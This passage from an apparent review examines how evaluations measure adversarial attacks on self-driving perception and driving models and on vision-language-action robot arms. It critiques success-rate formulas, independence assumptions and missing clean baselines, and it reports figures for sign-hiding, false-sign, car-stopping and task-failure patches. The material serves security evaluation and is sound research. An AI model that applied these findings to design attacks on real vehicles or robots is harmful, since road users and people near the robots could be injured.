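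Because the car stores a sign after a single detection, an attacker needs to succeed only once to create a false sign, but must succeed throughout the car's approach to hide a real one.

Let d be the distance from which the car can detect a clean sign, and t the shortest time it needs to store one. At speed v, the approach contains m = d/(vt) segments, each just long enough for the car to store the sign. If fⱼ is the chance that the attack succeeds in segment j, and the segments are independent, then

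system-level hiding rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

For a false sign, the attacker fails only by failing in every segment, so

system-level false-sign rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If each attack has a 50 per cent chance of success in each of five segments, the hiding rate is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, and the false-sign rate is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9 per cent. The usual average would be 50 per cent for both attacks.

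Measured distance ranges rarely match these segments exactly. If there are n measured ranges, the paper raises each measured rate to the power m/n. A car that needs twice as long to store a sign has half as many chances to store it, which raises the hiding rate.

The published figures for RP₂, in six five-metre ranges from the nearest to the farthest, are 41.8, 10.0, 23.8, 65.4, 99.9 and 100 per cent. They average 56.8 per cent, and their product is 0.65 per cent. The paper's system-level rate is higher, at 6.6 per cent, because it averages over three speeds and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The formula gives about 20 per cent at 35 mph with a storage time of one second, but almost zero with very short storage times. The next table compares the percentages for the three hiding attacks when the attacker has full access to the detector.

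| Attack | Average per frame | Weakest range | Product of six ranges | Published system-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8 | 10.0 | 0.65 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 3.1 | 0.08 | 5.2 |

The fall for RP₂ looks steeper than it should because the starting average is inflated. The six rates are identical to those in the 2023 study, where YOLOv2 missed even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Excluding the last two ranges lowers the average to 35 per cent but hardly changes the product, because the rates for those ranges are 99.9 and 100 per cent.

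Wang and colleagues assume that the segments are independent, without testing it. The assumption is probably false, because the camera sees the same print in the same light throughout an approach. If the segments were fully dependent, an attack with a 50 per cent rate would work either for the whole approach or not at all. The hiding rate and the false-sign rate would then both be 50 per cent, instead of 3.1 and 96.9 per cent.

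However the results in different ranges depend on one another, an attack can't succeed in every range more often than it succeeds in its weakest one, and it can't fail overall more often than the sum of its failure rates in the separate ranges. If five metres is enough for the car to store a sign, RP₂'s hiding rate lies between 0 and 10 per cent, and SIB's between 22 and 57. (FTE's published 5.2 per cent exceeds its success rate in its weakest range only because some of the assumed storage times are longer than a car takes to cover five metres.) RP₂ therefore still rarely hides a sign from a car with this kind of memory, but the exact figure for SIB depends heavily on the independence assumption. Evaluators could easily test that assumption by filming complete approaches and comparing the share in which the sign stayed hidden throughout with the product of the success rates in the separate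 ranges.

The formulas can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Per frame, SIB was about three times as successful at hiding a sign as at creating a false one. At the system level, the paper puts the success rate at 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for false signs. False signs may be the greater danger for these cars, although the commercial tests covered only hiding.

Memory explains less about the car tests than the paper suggests. The one car that didn't store signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car the attacks fooled does store them. A simpler explanation for most of the failed attacks is that patterns designed on public detectors didn't transfer to the cars' own software. The low test speed probably also made hiding signs harder. At 5 mph, a car has five times as many segments in which to store a sign as at 25 mph, so by the paper's formula the same patterns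 could work better on a real road.

### Driving models that go straight from image to action

Some driving models turn camera images directly into steering and braking commands, or into a planned path, without listing the signs they detect. Because these models produce no sign labels to check, evaluators judge failure by what the vehicle does. This requires a closed-loop test, in which each action changes the next image the model receives. A wrong steering command may lead to a worse view in the next image, or the model may correct the error.

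In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving systems from a public competition in the CARLA simulator, without changing the systems' code. The attacker knew the parameters of the image model but not the rest of the system, and placed a fixed patch on a surface such as a road or building. Some patches were designed to stop the car and others to steer it out of its lane.

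Attacks that stopped the car often worked across systems. Steering attacks needed more tailoring, because other software could overrule the misled model. Two of the systems, NEAT and TCP, compare the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards that point if the path differs too much from it. An evaluator who recorded only the model's output would count the attack as a success even though the car stayed on course. The GPS check depends on correct route data, and it does nothing about a car that has stopped in traffic.

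The choice of system-level measure also matters. *AD²* (2026) attacks two other CARLA driving models and evaluates them with the simulator's standard driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and running a stop sign multiplies it by 0.8. A car that completes its route but does both scores 40 per cent, the same as one that stops 40 per cent of the way along without an infraction. Evaluators should therefore report collisions, violations and route completion separately alongside the combined score.

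Experiments on moving hardware are rarer and usually small. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran ten trials of each attack on a small wheeled robot that follows a track. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. Projected false lane lines changed the steering value by 0.27 on average, and PGD on the camera images changed it by 0.42.

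Some of the steering deviation under PGD may come from late commands rather than altered pixels, because the attack ran on the robot's own processor, where it increased processing time more than thirtyfold and cut the frame rate by 68.5 per cent. The attack's perturbation limit was also equivalent to about 57 steps per pixel value, compared with 8 in the usual benchmark. The study measured steering deviation, not how often the robot left the track, so it gives no system-level success rate.

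### Robot arms

Robots that handle objects increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The natural measure is task success, such as whether the robot puts the bread in the basket. Evaluations need the clean rate here too, because these robots can fail often even without an attack.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four simulated control systems that carry an internal estimate of their surroundings from one frame to the next. The attacks altered every frame, only the first or second half of a run, or one frame at regular intervals. Early and frequent changes did the most harm across 20 tasks. An early error can remain in the internal estimate after the images return to normal, so the task may still fail.

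In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also sees only the start of a task, by default 40 frames, and must then fix one patch for the rest of the run. In simulation, 72 to 90 per cent of runs failed, depending on the type of task, compared with 46 to 62 per cent for three earlier attacks under the same limit. With only ten frames, the share of runs that failed under the new attack fell to 33 per cent on one type of task but stayed at 83 per cent on another. These simulated rates count every failed run, including any that would have failed without a patch. The researchers also report markedly lower task success on physical robots.

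*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports an ASR of 100 per cent, but the robot model already failed 23.5 per cent of runs without a patch and 39.5 per cent with a harmless one. The attack therefore raised the failure rate by 76.5 points, of which 16 came from having any patch in view and 60.5 from the adversarial pattern. The physical test was a demonstration on one task, in which a real arm stopped when the researchers put the printed patch in front of the camera, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop, but it does not give a failure rate.

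An attack tested on a physical robot can still be digital. *PASA-KV* (2026) ran ten trials per task on a real arm, but the patch had a fixed position in the head camera's image and its design included no simulated changes of view. This seems closer to altering the image file than to placing a sticker in the room. The study handled one common problem well by excluding a drawer task that the robot failed in all ten trials without any attack. Including it would have added ten "successful" attacks that had no effect on the outcome.

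*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a transfer rate, the percentage of an attack's effect in simulation that remains on a physical robot. If an attack lowers task success by 40 percentage points in simulation and 30 on the robot, the transfer rate is 75 per cent. The rate is meaningful only if the tasks and clean success rates are similar in both settings. The same study found that an adversarial object visible to only one of the robot's cameras still lowered success by 14.3 to 18.6 per cent, so an attacker may not need to control every view.

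The word "physical" in a results table can also mislead. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed patches on one model and tested them on others. A patch trained on simulated images lowered one model's average task success from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent. In the results labelled "physical", the patch was trained on images from real robots, and success fell to 40.25 per cent. All the runs were in simulation, so neither figure is a success rate for a real arm.
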